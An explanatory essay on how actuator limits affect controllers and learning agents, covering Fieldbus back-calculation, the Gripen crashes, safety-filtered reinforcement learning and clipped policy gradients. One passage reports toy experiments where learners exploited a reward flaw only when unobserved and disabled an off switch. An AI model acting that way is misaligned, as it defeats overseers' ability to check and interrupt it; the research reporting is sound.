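Foundation Fieldbus is a digital standard for connecting industrial instruments and controllers. Engineers build control systems in it by linking function blocks, such as a PID controller or a valve output. One link carries the upper block's request down to the lower block. Another carries a value and a status back up, from the lower block's back-calculation output (BKCAL_OUT) to the upper block's back-calculation input (BKCAL_IN).

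| What travels up | What it contains | How the upper block uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The lower block's target after limiting, or its measurement | Starts from this value when the cascade is reconnected, so the output doesn't jump |
| Limit status | High limited, low limited or not limited | Stops integrating in the blocked direction |
| "Not selected" | Another controller currently has control | Adjusts its integral to prevent windup |
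| Cascade open | The lower block isn't following requests from above | Stops normal control and waits to be initialised |

According to the manual *Pr 5350*, BKCAL_OUT can carry either the target after limiting or the measured value. In the steam example, 90 is a legal target for the flow controller, so the first option sends back the 90 that the temperature controller already had, and only the limit status reveals the problem. The second option sends back the measured value of 60, which shows the shortfall directly.

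The blocks include some hysteresis to keep the status from flickering on and off. Endress+Hauser explains in the manual for its *FOUNDATION Fieldbus temperature transmitter* that a block reports "High Limited" when its calculated output exceeds the upper limit, and keeps reporting it until the output has fallen below the limit by a set margin.

Other systems send only flags. Rockwell Automation's *Primary Loop Control* describes two outputs, one for each direction, that a designer connects to the windup inputs of the primary loop. In an open-source example from the documentation of OpenModelica, a simulation tool, the outer controller doesn't receive the values at which the inner one saturates. Instead, the inner controller turns on a signal called satHi when it reaches its upper limit. The designer connects satHi to the outer controller's forbidIncrement input, which prevents that controller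 from raising its request.

A flag works well if the limit doesn't change. In the steam example, the request would stop at 62.5, and the flow would respond on the first step after the target dropped to 70. But suppose the steam pressure falls further while the request is frozen, so the open valve delivers only 40 kg/h and the tank cools to 60 °C. The flag stays the same. If the target then drops to 50, the request falls by 5 per step from 62.5, and the flow doesn't change until the fifth step. A controller that receives the measured flow would request 35 on the first step.

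All of this depends on someone connecting the signals. In *BKCAL_IN/BKCAL_OUT in cascate loops*, a post on National Instruments' forum, a user reports that the inner loop frequently reaches its maximum while the outer loop's output keeps rising, and asks how to wire the back-calculation pins. It is also unclear what to connect when one upper controller has several lower ones. Kerina, writing on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, had a level controller with up to ten flow controllers below it, of which operators might have five in service, and could find examples only for a single pair. With five in service, the level controller should stop raising its request only when all five have reached their limits, because if four valves are fully open, it can still get more flow from the fifth. A signal that reports a limit when any one of them is limited would stop it too early.

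### How far the news travels

Each link covers one level. A third controller above the temperature controller receives the valve's status only if the temperature controller passes it on. The links prevent windup, but they don't notify whoever chose the 85 °C target that it is out of reach.

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has more layers. On a multicopter, a velocity controller commands an acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller turns the tilt into a rotation rate, and a rate controller turns that into a torque. At the bottom, a control allocator divides torque and thrust among the motors. Limits occur at several of these levels. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows that the software gives priority to vertical thrust and limits horizontal thrust to what remains:

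horizontal limit = √(maximum² − vertical²)

If thrust has a maximum magnitude of 1, a vertical thrust of 0.6 leaves 0.8 for horizontal movement, and a vertical thrust of 0.8 leaves 0.6. A sideways command that worked in level flight can therefore exceed the limit during a climb.

*ControlAllocatorStatus (UORB message)*, the page for the status message from PX4's allocator, lists a flag for whether the motors achieved the requested torque, another for thrust, and a saturation status for each actuator. The message also includes the torque shortfall on each of three axes, which an older version of the page defines as the torque requested minus the torque allocated. If the rate controller requests 0.5 on one axis and the motors can provide 0.3, the listed shortfall is 0.2.

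PX4 publishes this message on an internal bus, where any component can read it. The rate controller, directly above the allocator, uses it to stop its integral from growing in the direction of the shortfall. The velocity controller, higher up, relies on separate anti-windup that clamps its own integral. The component that chooses the route doesn't use the exact shortfall and has to infer the problem from the drone's motion.

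### Why a rate limit causes delay

A rate limit causes more trouble for the layers above than a size limit, because it affects the timing of the response as well as its size. Suppose a pilot quickly raises the command for an aircraft's control surface to 20°, then starts easing it back to 15° when the surface has only reached 5°. The pilot is now reducing the command, but the surface keeps rising until it meets the command, and only then reverses.

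For a command that swings back and forth, the delay is easy to calculate. Let the command swing by A degrees to each side, f times a second, and let the surface move at no more than R degrees per second. If the surface is moving at full rate throughout, it reaches R/4f degrees to each side and reverses where it meets the command. Its lag φ, as an angle in the cycle, satisfies

cos φ = R / (4Af)

With R = 40 and one swing per second, a command of ±15° moves the surface by ±10°, with a lag of 48°, or 0.13 seconds. If the pilot doubles the command to ±30°, the surface still moves by ±10°, but the lag rises to 71°, or 0.20 seconds. A pilot who reacts to a sluggish aircraft with bigger stick movements therefore increases the delay without moving the surface any further.

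Delay is dangerous in a feedback loop because a late enough correction pushes in the wrong direction. Designers measure a loop's tolerance for delay as its phase margin, the extra lag it can take before its oscillations stop dying out. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives a typical margin of 45° for the Gripen, a Swedish fighter. Comparing this with the 48° above shows how quickly a rate limit can use up the tolerance of a well-designed loop, though the comparison is only rough because the surface also moves less than commanded, which changes the margin.

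### The Gripen crashes

The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer has to move the control surfaces constantly to keep it steady. The pilot's commands move the same surfaces, which can only move so fast. A pilot who asks for too much can therefore leave the computer unable to make the corrections it needs to stabilise the aircraft.

Saab lost its first Gripen prototype on 2 February 1989. Aeroseum's *The Gripen* recounts that test pilot Lars Rådeström was coming in to land from the aircraft's sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side. Rådeström was also the pilot in the second crash, on 8 August 1993, during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), attributes both crashes to shortcomings in the control system and reconstructs the second in detail from the flight recorders.

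The aircraft was coming out of a slow left turn at a height of 270 metres. The pilot moved the stick right to level the wings, about as far as in that morning's rehearsal. But an automatic trim function had switched off during the turn, as designed, and the pilot was already holding the stick 2° to the right to compensate, so the same movement briefly took the stick to its maximum. The aircraft rolled harder than expected. The pilot reversed the stick to stop the roll, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed.

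From then on, the delay between the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's response grew. The aircraft rolled past level, first one way and then the other, while its nose rose and fell. Because of the delays, the stabilising system was also pushing the nose up when the pilot pulled back to raise it, and the nose rose sharply. The control surfaces could no longer move fast enough to stop it, and eventually they could not move far enough either. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward without effect, and the aircraft stalled. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the roll began. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

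SHK found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The control system worked as designed, but the design let the pilot give commands that the surfaces could not carry out in time. The result was a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's reflexive corrections keep the aircraft swinging. Often the pilot can stop it only by letting go of the stick.

The pilot had almost no information about the limit. In older aircraft, a mechanical connection to the control surfaces let pilots feel resistance through the stick. The Gripen's stick had only springs, which gave the same resistance whatever the surfaces were doing. A warning told the pilot when the surfaces were moving at full rate, but the engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. With other delays in the system, this warning came 2 seconds late,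 after the pilot had lost control. Test pilots had earlier found it distracting in hard manoeuvres where they noticed no loss of handling, and had recommended making it less sensitive or removing it.

Earlier tests had pointed to the danger. In Saab's simulations of the effect, pilots had to compensate very extensively to keep control once the wing surfaces moved at their maximum speed for more than about 2% of the task. During work on the software later installed in the crashed aircraft, a test engineer made the simulated Gripen stall with a few full stick movements. The reviewers considered the margin sufficient because they didn't expect pilots to fly that way. SHK called the judgement reasonable but thought the finding should have led to a deeper analysis. In comparable landings, all three test pilots also moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air, so they were less likely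 to reach the limit in the simulator.

After the crash, a joint group from Saab and the defence procurement agency recommended a channel to warn the pilot of an approaching overload in time to ease off. It considered feedback through the stick desirable but too complex to be worth adding. French officials told SHK about a different approach, used for their Rafale fighter. Its designers search for every case in which a pilot's commands could reach a physical limit, then restrict those commands in software, accepting some loss of performance.

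### Saab's phase-compensated rate limiter

Saab's solution was also in software, but it changed how the limiter behaves when a command is too fast. Lars Rundqwist, who had earlier reviewed anti-windup schemes with Åström, helped develop it. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) presented it as a new method, and the European patent (2002) dates the first application to May 1994, less than ten months after the Stockholm crash.

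The software already contained rate limiters, which held back commands before they could push the hydraulics to their own maximum speed. The computer therefore had both the signal going into the limiter and the one coming out. Saab's US patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, feeds the gap between them back to the input. Write c for the incoming command, v for the signal that enters the limiter and u for the one that leaves it. Then

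v = c + d,  τ dd/dt = K(u − v) − d

The correction d is a smoothed copy of the gap, multiplied by K (the recommended range in the patent is 5 to 10). The time constant τ sets how slowly d changes. For slow commands, the gap is zero and the correction fades, so the surface goes where the pilot asks.

Suppose again that the surface is at 5° and the command is 20°, with K = 9. If the correction has had time to settle, d is −13.5° and v is 6.5°, just above the surface's position. When the pilot eases the command back to 15°, d can't change instantly, so v drops to 1.5°. This is below 5°, so the surface reverses at once, whereas with an ordinary rate limiter it would have kept rising.

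This feedback corrects for the delay caused by the limiter itself, not for a stored integral as back-calculation does. It makes the surface follow the direction of the pilot's latest movement even while the surface is far from the commanded position. However, after a large, sustained command, the surface takes longer to reach full deflection because the correction has to fade first.

In the basic circuit, rapid vibration in the command, for example from a flexing airframe or a faulty sensor, may block the slower commands that the pilot intends. The patent's preferred version therefore splits the command with a filter. The slow part goes through the compensated limiter and the fast part bypasses it. The circuit then adds the two parts and passes the sum through a second, ordinary limiter, so the result never exceeds the permitted rate.

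Flight International reported that Saab had completed initial flight trials of software with 11 such filters, covering pitch, roll and yaw, and that the software eliminated the delay when a pilot rapidly reversed the stick. After 30 test flights, Saab was to install the software in all the development aircraft for further testing, and then in production aircraft. The pilot still got no message when the executed action differed from the command, but the aircraft responded promptly in the direction the pilot expected, without the delay that had driven the oscillation.

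*A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) proposes the same kind of limiter for large aeroplanes, where faster actuators would add a lot of weight and cost. It describes the onset of pilot-induced oscillation under rate limiting as "cliff-like". The proposed limiter can stay inactive during normal flight, when commands are small.

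## When is it harmless for a learning planner not to know?

The controllers in the last two sections followed fixed rules, so an engineer had to correct them for the limit. A planner that learns by trial and error can instead learn what its commands do with the limiter in place. Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner can request any speed from 0 to 30 m/s, and the limiter caps the speed at 10 m/s. When the planner requests 30 m/s, it observes the delivery time and battery use that result from driving at 10 m/s. It doesn't need to know the actual speed if it only has to find the command with the best results.

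### The limiter as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the reward r(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to a new state s′ depend only on the current state s and action a, and on nothing earlier. Now let φ(s, v) stand for the action that the limiter executes when the planner commands v in state s. The planner then faces the process

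P_φ(s′ | s, v) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, v)),  r_φ(s, v) = r(s, φ(s, v))

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "filtered MDP" for an MDP with the limiter built into its rules. It is still an ordinary MDP, so the usual learning methods apply to it.

They wanted to know whether a planner that learns this way does as well as it safely could. Their answer depends on how they define the safe set and a perfect safety filter. The safe set contains every state from which it is possible to avoid failure forever. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall one metre away hasn't failed yet, but it is outside the set because it can't stop in time. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the set. A perfect safety filter replaces every unsafe command with a safe action and passes on every safe command unchanged.

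Oh and colleagues assume that such a filter exists, that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. They prove that the system then stays safe throughout training, whatever the planner commands, and that algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converge on the filtered one. Finally, if a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the policy run through the same filter achieves a return within ε of the best that any always-safe policy could achieve.

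The last result follows from comparing two equations. With the filter in place, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all commands v of [ r(s, φ(s, v)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where E V(s′) is the average value of the next state. For a planner that knew the rules and used only safe actions, the equation would be

V(s) = max over safe actions u of [ r(s, u) + γ E V(s′) ]

Every command v gives a safe action φ(s, v), and every safe action comes from at least one command. Both maxima are therefore over the same results, although the first includes some of them more than once. The vehicle's 31 whole-number commands from 0 to 30 produce only 11 different speeds, so the best of the 31 results is also the best of the 11. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

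The same reasoning covers any fixed limiter whose response depends only on the state and the command. The planner can learn to get the best result the limiter allows. The limiter has to be perfect only if that result must match the best safe policy.

### Tests of the theorem

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) includes a test simple enough to have an exact answer. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration. Its reward rises as it gets closer to +2 or −2, but it has to stay between −1 and 1. The best possible controller scores −219.37, and a policy trained through an exact filter scored −219.40 with a safety rate of 100%.

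Oh and colleagues used harder tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. Their robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed spot without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more for driving fast along a circle and must again stay inside a wall. The car's sensors supply 40 or more numbers at each step, too many to compute an exact filter, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to provide a fallback policy for avoiding failure.

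They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter relies on the estimate alone. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop. Since a stopped car is safe, this filter is reliable even when the estimate is wrong.

The policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The two baselines were SAC without a filter, in which a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected total violation within a set limit. Each method had five runs with different random seeds, and the main comparisons used 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

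With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations on either task in any run. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies matched the final return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO took much longer to reach it. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest final return, probably because it lost no time to crashes. These counts cover only the training of the task policy. Training the filter's networks took another 2 million steps, more than ten times the number allotted to either task.

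### A command of 30 that finally takes effect

In all these experiments, the filter stayed in place after training. Suppose instead that someone removes the delivery vehicle's cap. During training, every command from 10 to 30 had the same result, so training did not favor any of them. A planner that settled on 30 would now send the vehicle at 30 m/s into a bend that is safe only up to 12 m/s, while one that settled on 10 would drive as before. The two planners would have scored the same in every test with the cap in place, and only their commands would have shown the difference.

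In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated teams of robots to reach their goals without hitting one another or any obstacles. When they trained SAC with a safety filter and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

They explain that the filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe commands, so the planner overvalued those commands. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the planner had no experience of handling them. Learning from the executed actions addresses only the first problem. They therefore also generated artificial near-collisions, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to imitate the filter. Policies trained this way on local observations had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. Versions that observed the whole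 scene still collided in up to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns generally that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. The policy also can't correct itself when the filter changes, because its training is usually over by then. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, compare this with a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

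Changes to the filter are less of a problem while the policy is still learning. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter and policy together, so the filter kept changing as the policy learned. The policy scored 19.20 on a circle-driving task like the one above. A new policy trained with the finished filter from the start scored 18.46, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Adding a limiter to a finished policy is usually safer than removing one, but the policy may perform badly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. For the matches, the researchers added a filter to four policies that had trained without one. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage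 points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points and remained far below the 76.5% of a policy that had trained with the filter. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

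The ablation tests in *FAITH* also suggest that a planner can do without a description of its limiter but needs to train with the limiter in place. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the policy through the filter, its score on the circle task fell from 19.20 to 8.96.

An opponent that is also learning is another source of change. Wu and colleagues note that the single-agent theorem doesn't carry over directly to competitive games, but they prove a version for two players. Suppose both players have perfect filters and have reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. Their filtered behaviour is then also an equilibrium of the original game, as long as both restrict themselves to safe play.

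### A motor temperature the planner can't see

The theorem allows the filter's response to depend on the state, but assumes the planner observes that state. This assumption fails if the planner has no temperature reading for the motor whose cap drops from 10 m/s to 6 m/s when it is hot.

Not knowing the temperature hurts a planner's results only if the planner would act differently if it knew. Suppose a delivery to a shop 480 metres away earns 10 points if the vehicle arrives within 60 seconds and nothing if it is late, while a delivery to a nearby locker always earns 4. The trip to the shop takes 48 seconds when the motor is cold and the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, and 80 seconds when the motor is hot and it travels at 6 m/s. If the motor is hot half the time, a planner with a temperature reading averages 7 points by going to the shop when the motor is cold and to the locker when it is hot.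 A planner without the reading averages 5 by always going to the shop, or 4 by always going to the locker. More training can't raise its average above 5 if it has to choose a destination at the start. If there were no locker, both planners would always go to the shop and average 5, so the reading wouldn't improve the score.

The planner can recover part of the loss if it measures its speed. After a few seconds at 6 m/s, it could turn back to the locker. A record of its commands wouldn't help, because it would have commanded full speed in both cases.

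*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a task, Evade, in which a limiter (called a shield in the paper) makes little difference even though the agent can't observe the full state. The shield often doesn't restrict the agent. When it does, the agent can easily take another action that is just as good, or scan its surroundings to narrow down which state it is in.

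### Limiters that refuse too much or too little

Real filters usually block some safe commands. If the delivery vehicle would be safe at 10 m/s but the limiter caps it at 8, neither training nor knowing about the cap will help the planner make up the lost time.

Zhang and colleagues measured such a loss on the object that has to stay between −1 and 1. They trained a second policy with a cruder filter, whose model left out the limit on acceleration. It scored −241.39, compared with −219.40 for the policy with the exact filter. Each policy was trained with its own filter, so the difference comes from the quality of the filter. Loosening the cruder filter didn't solve the problem, because at a looser setting the object left the permitted range in every episode.

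Filters that learn from camera images can be too strict because they can't tell a safe situation from a dangerous one and have to refuse both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded situations and actions into cells of similar cases. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action in order to accept none of the recorded dangerous actions. It then also refuses the safe actions in those cells, and the share of all safe actions that fall in those cells is the smallest share such a filter can refuse.

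They tested this on a planner that steers a ball through a maze with a block in it, using a compressed representation of the camera image. The minimum share was 96–97% for that representation and 44–46% for a separate one trained only to predict danger. They then ran two filters, each set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. These filters made finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so they refused fewer safe actions.

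| Filter | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Episodes ending in contact with a wall | Episodes ending in contact with the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Uses the planner's representation | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Uses the separate representation | 19% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The planner was not trained with any of these filters, yet it reached as many goals with the better one as it did with none. The result comes from one maze and one world model, but it shows that a planner can sometimes tolerate an unfamiliar filter if the filter rarely blocks safe actions.

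A filter can also accept too many actions. In the same experiment, the planner's representation left out the block, so the filter that used it accepted 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. A filter of the same design that used the separate representation accepted 3%.

In some situations a filter has no safe action left to choose, and the theorem excludes these by requiring a safe start. Zhang and colleagues designed their filter to choose the least harmful action in such cases. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that was pushed near an area representing a person. After a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the area. It stayed out of the area in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter, but its score for walking and balancing dropped by about a third.

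### Limited training

The theorem's final result applies to a planner that has come close to the best policy, and doesn't cover how long this takes. In the delivery example, two thirds of the commands between 0 and 30 produce 10 m/s, so a planner that tries commands at random learns relatively little about lower speeds. The proof of convergence also assumes that the planner keeps exploring widely enough with the filter in place. A filter can speed up learning by preventing crashes, as it did on the Circle task, but clipping can also slow or stall learning, as the next section explains.

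### Learners that ignore the limiter

The filtered MDP assumes that the learner links each result to the command that it gave. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study learners that link results to the executed action instead. They define a modified-action MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one more ingredient:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The definition is broader than φ(s, v) because the modification may depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might test the policy in a simulation before letting it act.

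Suppose the delivery vehicle can take a lane, which earns 2 points, or a main road, which earns 3 points at 30 m/s and 1 point at 10 m/s. On nine trips out of ten, a supervisor holds the vehicle to 10 m/s on the main road. Requesting 30 m/s there earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, so the lane is the better choice. A learner that records executed speeds correctly learns the reward for each speed, but whether it chooses the lane depends on how its algorithm values the main road.

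| Algorithm | How it values the main road | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action recorded there | 3 | Main road |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the action its policy would command there | 3 | Main road |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the actions executed there | 1.2 | Lane |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of each whole policy | 1.2 | Lane |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the actions. The proof requires the learner to keep experiencing every action in every state, so it doesn't apply if the limiter always blocks an action. Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it learns about the policy it is currently following. Earlier researchers had suggested that algorithms that learn this way take modifications into account.

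Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores them at the present one. It would avoid the main road, but once on it, it would still command 30. In some environments its equations have no solution, and Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only where one exists. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those that get more reward. This method directly maximises reward under the modifications, so it has an incentive to account for all of them.

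An experiment shows how much these algorithms' results can differ. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward. In the simulation, honest completion earns 0 and exploitation earns 1. In the real task, honest completion earns 2 and exploitation earns 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

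Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for 1 point. Evolution strategies found a policy that exploited the flaw in the real task but not in the simulation, for 3 points. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs.

The planners that ignored the limiter received the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the most desirable, because their behaviour exposes the flaw. In another test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, which then made many of its actions random. Q-learning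 and virtual Sarsa did worse here because they ignored this effect and drank the whisky. All three environments are tiny, so they show what each algorithm optimises for more than what a large neural network would do.

A designer can make Q-learning account for a modification by recording the command instead of the executed action, which makes the modification part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends solely on the state and the policy's choice in that state. It wouldn't work for the supervisor who checks the policy in a simulation, because the outcome in the real task depends on what the policy would do elsewhere. A later section compares the two ways of recording.

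### Conditions for safe silence

A learning planner can safely remain ignorant of its limiter if all of the following hold:

- The limiter treats a command in the same way whenever the situation looks the same to the planner, or the differences wouldn't change the planner's best choice.
- The same limiter operates during training and afterwards, or the planner can go on learning somewhere that mistakes are cheap.
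- The learner links results to its commands, or judges whole policies by their total reward.
- The limiter blocks what is dangerous and lets through what the task requires.
- Training is long enough and covers enough different commands.
- Nobody uses the planner's commands as a record of what happened.

The theorem concerns only rewards, so it doesn't cover the last condition. A planner can deliver every parcel as fast as the 10 m/s cap allows and still log an average speed of 30 m/s.

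## How does clipping mislead the assignment of credit?

A learning planner can do as well as its limiter allows, but only if training brings it close to the best policy. Clipping can hinder this because many training algorithms assign credit according to the size of the command, while the reward depends on the executed action. Beyond the limit, the size of the command no longer affects the reward.

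### Different commands, same reward

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, make a command more likely if it turned out better than average. When the command is a number, such as a speed, the policy is usually Gaussian. A neural network takes in the situation and outputs a mean μ, and the planner draws its command v from a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ. This random spread lets the planner try alternatives. The algorithm then moves the mean by

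Δμ = η A (v − μ)/σ²

where η is a small step size and A, the advantage, is the result minus the average result in that situation. The last factor, (v − μ)/σ², is the score. It is positive for commands above the mean and negative for commands below it, so if a faster command than usual earned more than usual, the mean rises. (In practice the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and the mean moves with them.) A single update is noisy, but the average of many points in the direction that raises the expected reward.

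With the limiter back in place, the delivery vehicle's speed is capped at 10 m/s, which is 1 when measured in tens of metres per second. If the planner's commands have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, half of them are above the cap. Commands of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 all make the vehicle drive at 1 and earn the same reward, but their scores are 0.4, 2 and 4. If driving at the cap is better than average, the command of 2 therefore raises the mean ten times as much as the command of 1.1.

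Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, proposed a way to remove this arbitrary variation. Since every command above the cap has the same result, all that matters is how likely the planner is to exceed the cap. They therefore gave all of these commands the same score, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as the mean moves:

score = d/dμ log P(v ≥ 1)

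With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 1.596. The table compares it with the usual score and with a third option, putting the executed action u into the usual formula in place of v.

| Command v | Executed u | Usual score | Clipped-action score | Usual formula with u in place of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.596 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.596 | 0 |
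| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.596 | 0 |
| Average of all commands above the cap | 1 | 1.596 | 1.596 | 0 |

For commands above the cap, the usual score also averages 1.596. Fujita and Maeda prove that the two scores' averages match for any limit and for a broad class of policies that includes the Gaussian. They match because the average of either score over a region, weighted by probability, is the rate at which the region's total probability changes. The usual update is therefore correct on average, but it is noisier than necessary because the usual scores above the cap vary around 1.596 with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

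### What the noise costs

Fujita and Maeda first tested the estimator on a problem with a single situation, in which the best action was zero and the limits were −1 and 1. The policy learned faster with it than with the usual update in every setting they tried, including one with 100 action components. The advantage was larger when the policy started with a wide spread or a mean far from zero, because more of its commands were clipped. The advantage almost disappeared when each update averaged 100 samples instead of 5, because averaging already removes most of the noise.

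They then trained PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that also restricts how much the policy can change per update, on ten simulated robot tasks. Each combination had 50 runs of a million steps. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raised the score. According to the paper's table of results, the estimator improved scores by a statistically significant amount on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO, and made none significantly worse. PPO probably gained more because it updates on batches of 64 actions, compared with 5,000 for TRPO.

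Most of the gains from the new estimator were modest. The largest came in runs of ten million steps on a simulated humanoid with 17 joint commands, where the average return rose from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. In runs of the same length on a task where the humanoid has to stand up, PPO did about 3% worse with the new estimator.

The estimator needs to know the limit, which may be fixed or depend on the state. When a designer is unsure of the limit, it is safer to assume a high one. Suppose a hot motor has lowered the limit to 0.6 but the estimator still assumes 1. Commands above 1 all have the same result, so giving them the same score is still correct, and commands between 0.6 and 1 only keep their usual noise. If the estimator instead assumes 0.6 when the limit is 1, it gives the same score to commands whose results differ, and the update is wrong on average.

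Fujita and Maeda require the components of a command to vary independently. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, drop this requirement and extend the idea to other ways of changing a command. They were training a policy for a video game in which some commands are directions. Their policy outputs an arrow of any length, but the game uses only its direction, so their estimator scores the direction and ignores the length.

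### Why some papers report bias

An update is biased if it is wrong even on average, so that more data doesn't correct it. Several papers say that clipping biases policy gradients, which seems to contradict the proof that the usual update is unbiased. Eisenach and colleagues describe two practices, and each claim applies to a different one. The proof applies when the environment clips the action and the algorithm updates on the unclipped command, which gives unnecessarily high variance. The bias arises when the algorithm updates on the clipped value, because it then learns from actions that its policy, as the formula describes it, did not draw.

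The second practice causes the bias, and the delivery vehicle example shows how large it can be. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed. With the mean command at 1, the average speed is 0.80, and the correct average of A times the score is 0.50. Commands below the cap contribute 0.34 and commands above it contribute 0.16. Putting u into the formula gives every command above the cap a score of zero, which removes the 0.16 and makes the update about a third too small. If the algorithm also uses the raw reward instead of the advantage, the result is −0.30, and training slows the vehicle down even though faster is better. With the usual score, the raw reward and the advantage give the same average update.

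The appendix to *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) derives the bias for this same substitution. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, also attribute it to using the clipped action in place of the unclipped one. Their accounts are compatible with the proof, because it covers an update that uses v throughout. A claim that "clipping causes bias" is hard to assess unless the paper says which action went into the formula. (The way an algorithm trains its critic can add a bias of its own, which the next section takes up.)

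### A mean that drifts past the limit

Even an unbiased update can leave the planner stuck. With the mean command at 1, half of the commands fall below the cap, and the vehicle averages 8 m/s. With the mean at 2, only 2% fall below it and the average is 9.96 m/s. With the mean at 3, the average is 10 m/s to within a fraction of a millimetre per second. As long as faster is better, the update correctly pushes the mean beyond the limit, because the planner's random variation then has less effect on the executed speed.

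Clipping causes trouble when the task changes. Suppose the shifts get longer and the vehicle now has to drive at 6 m/s to save its battery. With the mean at 1, many commands fall below the cap, and the planner soon learns that slower ones earn more reward. With the mean at 3, the cap is four standard deviations below it, and only about one command in 32,000 falls below the cap. A planner that issued one command a minute would take 22 days on average to issue one that slow. Until then, every command earns the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't push the mean in either direction.

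The clipped-action estimator doesn't solve this. With the mean at 3, it correctly gives each clipped command a score of about 0.0003, compared with 1.596 when the mean was at the cap, but this is far too small to learn from. Putting u into the formula gives a score of −8, but this doesn't reliably pull the mean back towards the limit as anti-windup does, because the algorithm multiplies the score by the advantage. The mean moves back if the critic slightly underestimates the reward for driving at the cap, which makes the advantage positive, but moves further out if the critic slightly overestimates it.

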